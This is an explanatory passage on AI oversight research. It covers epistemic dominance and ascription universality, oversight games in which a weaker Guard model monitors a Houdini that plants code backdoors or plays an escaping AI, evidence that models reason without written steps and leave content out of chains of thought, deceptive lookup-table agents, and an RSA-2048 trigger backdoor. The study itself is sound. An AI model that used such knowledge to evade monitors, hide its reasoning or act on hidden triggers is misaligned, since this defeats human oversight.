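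Alfour argued that the trained network would gradually stop being what matters. An AI that takes notes on the internet, uses tools and writes new programs becomes part of a larger system, which may make predictions and decisions that no single network contains. The planner's implicit beliefs would then be "not that big of a deal", and a supervisor that shared them would be judging only part of what was happening. He compared this to writing, states and markets, which in his view moved human societies further and further from what evolution had selected for.

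Christiano thought the argument didn't explain the difficulty. If an AI is hard to align because it will build or join another system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why that next system is hard to align. He also expected AI systems to get better at handling such changes as the changes sped up. Alfour agreed that he needed to show that the changes would speed up faster than the systems improved, but the debate didn't settle whether they would.

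### Games between unequal players

A direct test would count the facts that agents of increasing size use but their overseers cannot use. For this, researchers would need a list of what each agent knows, which the overseer lacks, so they have measured related things instead.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two language models. The Houdini tries to get something past the Guard, which is typically the less capable of the two. The researchers rate the players by *Elo*, the rating system used in chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

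p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins 50% of games. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins one in 101.

Every model has a general rating for its broad ability, and separate ratings for how well it plays Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues expect a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win, and once models were able enough to find this strategy, further ability did not improve their play. In a game like this, a much weaker overseer can still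 compete with the agent because the winning strategy is so simple.

The four oversight games are more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify one hidden opponent, who eliminates a player each night. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the Guard reads the transcript and decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a short program that must still pass its usual tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

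| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the checks span all 400 points. Every check has to succeed, so the researchers multiply the chances together and choose the number of checks that gives the highest product. Extra checks help only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose that both game ratings rise point for point with general ability and that the game gives the Guard a 400-point head start. A single Guard 400 points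 weaker than the Houdini then wins 50% of the time. With two checks of 200 points each, each Guard wins 76% of the time, and both win 58% of the time. A third check lowers the overall success rate to 56%. Without the head start, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one check and only 6% with two.

Engels and colleagues found that oversight failed more than 85% of the time in every game except Debate, and that success rates fell further with stronger agents. They contrast these failure rates with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage be below one in 10,000 per year.

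Some of the low rates have causes other than stronger agents being better at hiding things. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their planted faults worked. Working faults from stronger models fooled the Guard no more often than those from weaker models. In Wargames, the Houdini's general ability made little difference, so the low rate there is due more to weak Guards than to especially cunning agents.

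Elo also measures how often a model wins, not what it knows. A Guard can lose because it reasons worse about facts that both sides have. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini does know which input triggers the fault, and the Guard doesn't. But the Houdini knows this because it planted the fault as instructed, whereas the network-defence agent acts on a regularity it may be unable to state. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and the straight lines may not continue to today's models.

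### Reasoning without written steps

Current models usually write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. This gives an overseer a partial record of the agent's work in ordinary words, which is far easier to use than a list of multiplications. But a model that can work out more internally needs to write down less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

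In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

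At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied which parts of a model's development contribute to these changes. One is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves a model's reasoning without written steps, as do some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models have written can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought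 contains.

This links unstated reasoning to size, because larger networks trained on more text generally reach lower perplexity. Lower perplexity plausibly requires more unstated reasoning because texts leave steps out. If a textbook skips three lines of algebra, a network that predicts the next line well has to do something equivalent to those three lines internally. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation and calls on all the leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. draganover also mentions that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times. This allows more internal computation before each token, so design, as well as better prediction, may have contributed to the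 jump from 6 minutes to 40.

Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning does not necessarily create a knowledge gap, because anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem, and an overseer built from copies of the same model gains the same ability. Losing the written reasoning matters more for decisions that nobody can check afterwards, such as whether to block an upload. The engineer may be most likely to learn about the rhythm in the packets if the agent mentions it while working out what to do, and a more capable agent has less need to work that out in writing.

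## What would it take for an overseer to know everything the agent knows?

An engineer who knew everything the agent knows about an upload could score its decision fairly even if the agent never explained itself. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposed a preliminary definition of this kind of knowledge, which he called *ascription universality*. To *ascribe* a belief to a system is to treat the system as having that belief. Roughly, an overseer is ascription universal if its stated beliefs are at least as good as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to a computation up to a given size.

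In Christiano's notation, A is the overseer, a system that answers questions, and C is a computation, such as the agent, whose knowledge A has to match.

### What each side believes

You find out what A believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether an upload was a theft, A believes it probably was. This method would fail for a system that lies or doesn't understand the language, but Christiano only needs it for the overseer, whose answers people will use.

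C may not answer questions. The network-defence agent, for example, only blocks or allows uploads. Christiano therefore accepts any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. One is to ask how C's behaviour depends on the facts. Another is to assume that C has a goal and work out what it must believe for its choices to make sense. If a chess program is trying to win and gives up a pawn whenever this gains it three moves, then it believes that a pawn is worth three moves. Someone who assumes that the program is trying to pass for a human player will infer beliefs about people from the same moves.

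A single computation can have several sets of beliefs. A system that answers differently in Spanish and in English has one for each language, and a part of a program that arranges data in memory can have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. Christiano doesn't choose among them, because the overseer, A, has to do at least as well as every one. The methods for attributing beliefs to a computation don't have to be usable in practice, since they only define the standard A has to meet.

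### Comparing two forecasters

A better-informed forecaster can still be less accurate about some things. If a backup happens to follow an unfamiliar login, someone who learns about the login will think a theft more likely, which is further from the truth. Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third party, the observer. Suppose the observer is the company's head of security, who has to decide whether to let an overseer train the agent.

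Write E[X] for the value the observer expects a quantity X to have, E1[X] for the value the overseer expects, and E2[X] for the value the agent expects according to some way of ascribing beliefs to it. X can be any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as one that equals 1 if the upload is a theft and 0 if it isn't. Φ(E1, E2) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the agent, from the observer's standpoint, if for every X and every suitable Φ

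E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

The bar means "given". The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, nothing the observer could learn about the agent's beliefs would be a reason to depart from the overseer's estimate.

Suppose the observer's beliefs come from 120 past uploads. The agent notices only the timing of the packets. One possible overseer sees only the logins, and another sees both the logins and the packet timing.

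| Packet rhythm | Login | Uploads | Thefts | Agent's forecast of theft | Forecast from logins only | Forecast from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Unfamiliar | 10 | 9 | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Odd | Familiar | 10 | 3 | 60% | 3% | 30% |
| Normal | Unfamiliar | 10 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Normal | Familiar | 90 | 0 | 1% | 3% | 0% |

The overseer who sees only logins gave 100 uploads a 3% chance of being thefts, and exactly three were, so an observer who learns only that forecast should accept it. But if the observer also learns that the agent's forecast is 60%, the upload must belong in the second row, where three in ten were thefts. The left side of the equation is then 30% and the right side is still 3%, so this overseer does not dominate the agent.

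The overseer who sees both meets the condition. Suppose the observer learns only that the agent's estimate is 60%. The left side is then 12 thefts in 20 uploads, or 60%, and the right side is the average of this overseer's two possible estimates, 90% and 30%, which is also 60%. If the observer also learns that this overseer's estimate is 30%, both sides are 30%.

Dominance is a strong requirement because the observer must trust the overseer over both the agent and the observer's own initial opinion. If Φ is just "the overseer puts the chance of theft near 30%", the observer must adopt 30%, whatever they thought before.

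Φ also has to be what Christiano calls "nice", which means it should be simple to define and may constrain only finitely many of the forecasts, each with some margin of error. The margin prevents a paradox. Suppose X equals 1 exactly when the overseer's forecast of X is below 50%. Anyone who learns the precise forecast knows X and can correct the overseer. Someone who learns only that the forecast lies between 49% and 51% may be unable to improve on it.

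### From better beliefs to better rewards

The earlier argument for informed oversight assumed that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Dominance leads to the same conclusion without anyone having to list what either side knows.

Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer's reward be the value it expects, r(a) = E1[U(a)]. The agent has two possible actions, a1 and a2, and picks a1 because it earns the higher reward. Now take X to be U(a1) − U(a2), the amount by which a1 is really better. The overseer's estimate of this is E1[X] = r(a1) − r(a2), which is positive. Let Φ be the fact that it is positive, together with whatever else the observer has found out about the agent's beliefs. Dominance then gives

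E[U(a1) − U(a2) | Φ] = E[r(a1) − r(a2) | Φ] > 0.

So the observer expects a1 to be the better action. Suppose the observer discovers that the agent believes a1 will disable the monitoring. This would be alarming if the overseer merely had a good record, but if the overseer dominates the agent, its score already accounts for the damage to the monitoring.

The uploads in the second row show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose blocking a theft is worth 10 points more than allowing it, and blocking a genuine backup is worth 2 points less. The overseer who sees only logins expects blocking these uploads to be worth 0.03 × 10 − 0.97 × 2 = −1.64 points, so it rewards the agent for letting them through. The overseer who sees both expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = +1.6 points, which is what blocking them would have gained on average.

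The derivation assumes that the agent picks the action with the higher reward. A trained agent may do so reliably only in situations like those in its training. The derivation also assumes that the overseer's reward is an honest estimate of U. An overseer that knew an action was harmful but rewarded it anyway would satisfy the condition on beliefs and still train the agent badly.

### An overseer that grows with the agent

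No single overseer can dominate every computation, because a large enough computation will always know something the overseer doesn't. So Christiano defines a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources grow with C. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, if C has a budget of N steps, A[C] might need kN steps for some small constant k. The model for this is the universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

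In the *idealised* version, A[C] depends only on the size of C, and Christiano assumes perfect optimisation: the overseer can find the best of an enormous set of options without using any computation on the search. One of his designs uses two functions. Info(a, Q) rates how useful the advice a would be for answering the question Q, and Answer(Q, a) answers Q using a. The overseer uses the highest-rated advice among all strings about as long as the description of C. In the oracle model, where a cheating agent built its answer from a secret 80-bit string z, this overseer would find z immediately.

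The *practical* version drops free search but lets the overseer inspect C as a hint. In the oracle model, the hint would be the record of the agent's queries. For a neural network, it could be the training data, the weights, or what researchers can learn by studying the network's internal workings. Christiano's candidates in both versions include amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He thought none of his practical candidates would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism, and he didn't expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised form was. He focused on the idealised candidates to understand what universality requires without considering algorithmic difficulties.

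### What would be hard to know?

An overseer can know everything an agent knows without sharing all of the agent's true beliefs. Suppose one single-line program prints "yes" to an unsolved question and another prints "no". One of them is right, but the observer has no reason to trust it, so the overseer doesn't have to agree with it. Even when two programs give the same answer, the observer may trust the one that computed it but not the one that had it written in from the start.

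A trained agent is different because training selects for what works. Christiano describes a computation that searches through programs, keeps one, f, that predicts the answers to past questions, and applies f to new ones. An overseer has good reason to trust f even without understanding it, and so cannot ignore what f has learned. How hard that knowledge is to match depends on how f reaches its answers.

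Suppose f reasons by *deduction*, deriving an answer in a few steps from the facts in a question and some general rules, such as the rules of poker or the rule that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. An overseer who can see the past questions can follow the same steps and check the rules against the record with Bayes' theorem, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. Say the overseer starts out 1% confident in the twitching rule, which identifies Bob's bluffs 80% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it isn't. The rule's probability rises to 32% if it is right in 16 of 20 hands, and to 96% if it is right in 32 of 40. Once the overseer accepts the rules, it can derive whatever f derives from them.

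*Physical modelling* is harder. Suppose f simulates a room atom by atom to predict what will happen in it, and Alice and Bob are in the room. The simulation may determine whether Alice is angry, but it represents this only as the positions and speeds of atoms. The overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which specifies which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people. The overseer can test this hypothesis against things it already knows. If one cluster of atoms is supposed to be Alice's hand, it should move when other records show that Alice waved. Christiano hopes that finding the hypothesis is not much harder than finding the simulation was. He reasons that the search kept the simulation only because it predicted facts that people care about, so the simulation must already contain some of the correspondence.

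His example of *alien reasoning* is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers, and reporting one entry. The program doesn't label the rows. In the reading that makes sense of them, row i stands for some property X(i), which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the entry m(i, j) is the chance that X(i) and X(j) are both true. An entry on the diagonal, m(i, i), is then simply the chance that X(i) is true. The program makes the matrix obey several constraints:

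- If the context implies that X(i) is true, then m(i, j) = m(j, j).
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then m(i, j) ≤ m(i, k).
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite. If the entries are real chances, this always holds, because the expected square of any sum aX(1) + bX(2) + … cannot be negative.

Many matrices meet these constraints. The program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number computed from all the entries, and reports m(0, 0), the chance that the market rises.

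A tiny case shows that this can give sensible answers. Let X(1) be something certain, let X(2) be a cut in interest rates, and suppose the context says that the market always rises after a cut. If p is the chance that the market rises and q the chance of a cut, the constraints leave this matrix:

| | X(0): market rises | X(1): certain fact | X(2): rates cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0) | p | p | q |
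| X(1) | p | 1 | q |
| X(2) | q | q | q |

Its determinant is q(1 − p)(p − q), which is largest when p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. The context allows three combinations: a rise with a cut, a rise without one, and neither. Treating the three as equally likely gives the program's numbers.

The program reports only the 2/3. The 1/3 for a rate cut stays in the matrix, where nobody has checked it or labeled what it means. A universal overseer has to match that belief too, along with every other entry in a matrix that might have thousands of rows.

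An argument for why the method works would help, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on one. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding the program, a version people can follow may be much longer than the program, and some methods that work well may have no such argument. The overseer would have to infer what the rows mean from the program's success.

Christiano suggests how a careful Bayesian might do this. Such a complicated program is unlikely, on its face, to predict well, so the Bayesian looks for a simpler claim that would explain why it does. One candidate is that the rows really do stand for those properties, and that the world tends to resemble matrices with large determinants. This explains both why the constraints agree with known facts and why the forecasts come true. The rival claim is that a procedure with these constraints happens to forecast well,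 which leaves the agreement with known facts as a coincidence. Christiano hopes that the first claim is simpler exactly when people would accept it on reflection. He calls the discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that even applies to it. The case for universality is weakest for opaque methods that work without a known reason, which are also what trained networks are most likely to contain.

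He was more optimistic about agents that design other agents. If f designs a new method g, we trust g because we trust f and f has reasons to trust g. An overseer that dominates f knows those reasons too, and can use everything f knows to oversee g. This partly answers Alfour's concern about AIs that write new programs, but only if the overseer already dominates f.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, a good test case, compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and said of one solution that it simply came to his mind. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asked whether the tree of people called HCH could match an AI that proved theorems the way he did. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims, but Zhu saw no reason to think that putting the reasoning into words could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

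Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If proofs keep confirming Ramanujan's hunches about theorems, the overseer can rely on the next hunch without knowing where it came from. The overseer needs to do more only when the same intuitions also suggest things nobody can check.

Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation by using about k times as many steps, but Wei Dai worried that reverse-engineering a convoluted program might take far more. It could even require a new theory of how to guess sensibly about unproved mathematics. For a program that takes a million steps, the overseer would need ten million if k is 10, but a trillion if the requirement grows with the square of the number of steps. Another participant suggested treating any computation as suspect if HCH can't understand it within k times the steps it takes to run.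 That may be reasonable when HCH is checking its own work for tampering, but training an agent this way would mean adopting the policy of refusing whatever nobody understands, with all its drawbacks.

### Whose trust counts?

Dominance is about what the observer expects, and the observer may be wrong. *Towards formalizing universality* defends this focus on expectations by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. A technique that removes every reason to expect it has dealt with the worry, even though something bad may still happen.

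Dai asked whether "expect" here just means a probability above one half, and Christiano said it means something much stronger. If C is plotting something and A can't tell, the plotting should be no evidence that anything bad will follow. For instance, C might design a computer with a backdoor for an attacker, but if the backdoor would actually work, A[C] knows about it. C might also exploit a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences. But A[C] then knows about the flaw too, and if it keeps reasoning that way, it has in some sense endorsed the result. C could still succeed by luck, if it relies on an assumption that A thinks is silly but that turns out to be true.

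Universality is relative to the observer's own knowledge, so it is hard to transfer from one person to another. An overseer that relies on Alice's judgement cannot be universal from Paul's standpoint unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he does. Engineers at Google might therefore show that they expect their AI to serve its users, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano thought this was true of any product.

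A commenter pointed out that the equation fails if X is a random number that only the observer has thought of. The commenter proposed a weaker condition, in which the overseer's estimate of X only has to make all other information about E1 and E2 useless for predicting X:

E[X | E1[X]] = E[X | E1[X], Φ(E1, E2)].

Christiano gave a counterexample. Let Z0 and Z1 be bits that the overseer and the agent know but the observer doesn't. Let Y be a bit that only the observer knows, and let X be Z0 if Y is 0 and Z1 if Y is 1. Suppose Y is 1, Z0 is 0 and Z1 is 1. The overseer doesn't know whether X is Z0 or Z1, so its estimate of X is 0.5. From that estimate, the observer can work out that Z0 and Z1 differ, but still gives X an even chance of being 1. If the observer then learns that the overseer is sure Z1 is 1, the observer knows that X is 1. The extra information helped, so this condition also fails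 whenever the overseer lacks a fact that the observer has.

The problem is serious for designs that show each person only a small amount of text, since those people can't use everything they know. Such a design might be universal only from the standpoint of someone who knows less than we do, and Dai saw no reason to trust that standpoint over his own. Christiano compared this to learning that you would expect an AI to do well if you knew little chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that you could have predicted, but he thought you should be fairly reassured. He also called the difficulty an artefact of a deficient definition. A better definition would probably say what makes a belief justified, but philosophers have long worked on that question without producing an answer he could use.

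Researchers have since made a neighbouring idea more exact. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study how to estimate a mathematical quantity from incomplete arguments about it. Take the sixth decimal digit of each square root from √101 to √120, and let Y be the sum of these twenty digits. Before any calculation, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and with all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate given a set of arguments Π, and propose that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version, for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

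G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In other words, before the estimator sees the first proof, its best guess of its next estimate should be 90. Dominance is the similar requirement that the observer can never predict the overseer's error, X − E1[X], from anything about the two sets of beliefs. In the upload example, anyone who sees the agent's 60% can predict that an overseer's forecast of 3% is too low.

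An estimator could pass this test by treating questions about its own answers as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an objective test that needs no observer and requires the estimator's errors to average out over a known range of problems. Stricter forms of the test also require the errors to be uncorrelated with other simple predictors. The researchers found this hard to achieve even for a standard problem in statistics, estimating the expected product of several correlated quantities that each follow a bell curve. Computing an accurate estimate with a simple, linear form is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under certain assumptions. These estimators also weigh only the arguments they are given, whereas an overseer would have to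 find out what the agent's arguments are.

### Are there beliefs to find?

Christiano said the biggest source of informality in his definition was deciding which ways of ascribing beliefs are "reasonable." His guideline is that the method of ascription must not supply the knowledge itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" to every question will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied that knowledge themselves.

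Readers tested the idea on simpler programs, and one asked whether a program that converts images between formats has a belief about which format is better. Christiano allowed people to ascribe arbitrary beliefs, even a belief about which sums would please God, because an overseer can easily do better than an arbitrary belief. C is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

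This definition works better for the silly cases than for the atom-by-atom simulation. If inferring "Alice is angry" from the positions of atoms takes a great deal of computation, it is unclear whether that knowledge was already in the simulation or the translator worked it out. Under a strict definition, the overseer wouldn't have to know that Alice is angry, although people may need to know it. A generous definition could require the overseer to know things that nobody could extract from the simulation with a reasonable amount of computation.

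Another reader objected that beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour at all. If the network-defence agent blocks an upload, it may believe the upload is a theft and want to protect the company, or believe it is a backup and want to disrupt the company's work. He said he had shown that the same problem arises for preferences and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve it, a conclusion also stated in the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). On this view, people who interpret an imperfectly rational agent decide what it believes instead of discovering it.

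Christiano's definition avoids some of this objection because it doesn't have to choose one interpretation. He told another commenter that he wasn't assuming there was a fact about what a system believes. The overseer must do at least as well as the beliefs in both explanations of the blocked upload, and it may look inside the agent as well as at its behaviour. But the objection still applies to anyone who wants to confirm that an overseer has succeeded, because they need a way to find out what it was supposed to match.

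An agent's behaviour reveals more about its beliefs when its goal is known. If someone wants to win money, you can infer how likely they think an outcome is from the odds at which they switch sides of a bet. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. It shows that a model of the environment can be extracted from an agent's goal and its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to environments where chance plays a role. So a capable, general agent has something like beliefs for an overseer to match. But extracting them this way requires knowing the agent's goal,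 which is in doubt when an overseer suspects the agent of working against it.

### Where the knowledge came from, and what happens next

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) raises the possibility that an agent can act on knowledge it no longer contains. If an AI that deceives its programmers were replaced with a table listing what it would have said in every situation, the table would behave just as badly. But the table only looks up entries, so someone who studied its workings would find no hidden reasoning. Hubinger thought something similar could happen during distillation, when a powerful system trains a simpler one to give the same outputs.

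Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, but answered that the overseer should be compared with the whole training process that produced the table. His own hard cases have this form, since the search for f is part of the computation. Comparing the overseer with the whole process also helps with selection. If someone tries a million agents and keeps one that happens to fool the overseer, the overseer has to dominate the entire process, including the choice of agent. But this makes the overseer's task much larger. Hubinger points out that even researchers who could see everything inside a finished network might be unable to see what happened during training.

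An overseer that managed all this would know what the agent knows now, but the agent itself may not know how it will act later. Suppose the network-defence agent relies on the odd rhythm, and next year the company installs backup software that sends its data in the same rhythm. The agent will block every backup, even though neither it nor the overseer hid anything and both were right about the uploads they had seen.

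Christiano also considered a deliberately silly agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The agent doesn't know the factors, so it does nothing bad in training, and a fully informed overseer will score all its actions highly. Even a tester who understands the agent perfectly can't produce the input that makes it misbehave without factoring the number. Christiano suggested letting testers describe a situation without constructing it, for example "the agent sees the factors of RSA-2048", and training the agent to behave acceptably under such descriptions. The descriptions need limits, because no agent can behave acceptably in a situation described as "the agent does something terrible". Testers would also have to know enough about the agent's inner workings to think of mentioning the factors.

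Watching what the agent does won't fill this gap either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent might do in settings where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so an overseer who wants to know more about the agent's future actions needs another source of information.

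## Can an overseer built from many copies of the agent close the gap?

If watching an agent doesn't reveal enough about it, an overseer can also question it. In amplification, the overseer questions many copies of the agent at once. In debate, a related method, one copy earns rewards for finding fault with what another copy says. Both methods give the overseer the agent's speed and skill, but they close the knowledge gap only if what the agent knows eventually appears in one of the answers.

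### What more calls can add

With a bigger budget, the overseer can run more copies and read more. An engineer might read a few pages of logs, while a thousand copies can each read a different hour of traffic. Using more copies also reduces careless mistakes. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time.

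A larger budget doesn't help the overseer learn a fact that none of the copies' answers contain. In the example of the 120 past uploads, the overseer that saw only logins assigned a 3% chance of theft to a group of uploads in which 30% were thefts. A thousand copies that each study only the logins will still arrive at 3%.

The overseer could search for the missing fact by giving a copy the raw packets, changing one feature at a time and checking whether the copy still blocks the upload. If the packets have 200 features, this takes 200 calls. If the copy reacts only to a combination of three features, there are about 1.3 million combinations to try. Making many calls therefore helps, provided that somebody has put the rhythm on the list of features. Even then, the overseer learns only that the agent reacts to the rhythm, and still has to find out whether the rhythm is a sign of theft.

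### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested amplification on toy problems that left out this difficulty. Each problem came with a set of facts, such as which points connect to which, and the agent received all of them. A hand-written program stood in for the person. It could ask the agent subquestions or look up single facts, which were always correct.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times training consulted the program |
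|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many shuffles? | Halve the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
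| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points on a map of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The problems started at size 8 and grew in steps to size 64, one step each time the agent matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. In the shuffling task, the amplified system stayed more accurate than the agent it was teaching, but its accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting because it needed several correct subanswers at once. If two subanswers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time.

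The shortest-path task shows how copies of an agent can find something that none of them knew. To find the first point on a route, the program asks the agent for a suggestion. It then asks the agent for another or picks a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever of the two the agent reports to be closer. The agent's early suggestions are useless, but the random picks are occasionally better, and the agent learns from the comparisons. More calls therefore produce new knowledge when trial and error can turn up a good answer and the agent can recognise it. The agent could recognise good answers on this map because the distances followed from facts the program could look up.

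For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared amplification to a human organisation, but one with fewer handicaps. The copies have no office politics or conflicting interests, they can work one after another, and a team that does only 10% better than a single copy still gives the agent something to learn from. To judge a plan for a city's transit system, some copies might estimate construction costs while others look at delays or at which neighbourhoods lose service. This is a sensible way to organise the questions people know to ask. But if the agent has learned from old records that a certain kind of layout tends to fail, and cannot say why, none of those subquestions will reveal what it has learned.

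### Starting from the agent's own weights

An overseer can start from the agent's weights instead of only exchanging text with the agent. Developers can copy the network and train the copy to score actions, or train one network in both roles, like the planner and supervisor Christiano and Alfour discussed. In the 2018 experiments, the amplified system used an average of the agent's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which kept learning stable but left the overseer slightly behind the agent.

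An overseer built from copies of the agent shares its weights and therefore its abilities. If the overseer receives the raw packets, its network will respond to the odd rhythm just as the agent's does. But the engineer needs an answer to a question such as "Was this a theft?" or "Will this change blind our monitoring?", and the copies, like the agent, have only learned to block or allow. Asking a copy whether it would have blocked the upload doesn't help, because the same network would make the same decision, and an overseer that relies on this reply will approve whatever the agent does.

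Somebody therefore has to train the copy to turn its internal response into an answer, using examples where people already know what happened. Even in mathematics, an overseer can get little benefit from a network's ability to spot errors, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one network both to solve problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. When they used the answer key to reward the critic for sorting right solutions from wrong ones, it learned to sort them accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it made slow progress, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy.

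### Paying for the overseer

Let c be the cost of one action by the agent. If the overseer costs k times as much and scores a fraction f of the actions, the total cost per action is

c(1 + kf).

If an overseer uses ten times as much compute as the agent, scoring one action in ten doubles the total compute, while scoring one in a hundred adds only 10%. An overseer that makes a thousand calls per judgement can score one action in ten thousand for the same 10% increase. The 2018 experiments saved compute by reusing answers. Each answer took between three and ten calls to the agent, and as many to a model that imitated the program, but the agent trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much compute as learning from them.

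An overseer that checks a random 1% of actions will miss 99 out of every 100 harmful ones. Developers can train a model that needs less compute to predict the overseer's scores for the rest, but the agent then learns to take actions that this model scores highly, including those it scores wrongly. Wei Dai also doubted that an agent trained this way would stay competitive, because it might use much of its capacity to model a complicated overseer, while a rival with a simple reward could use that capacity for the task.

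### An opponent with the same knowledge

Amplification requires someone to think of the right question, and debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents against each other in a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

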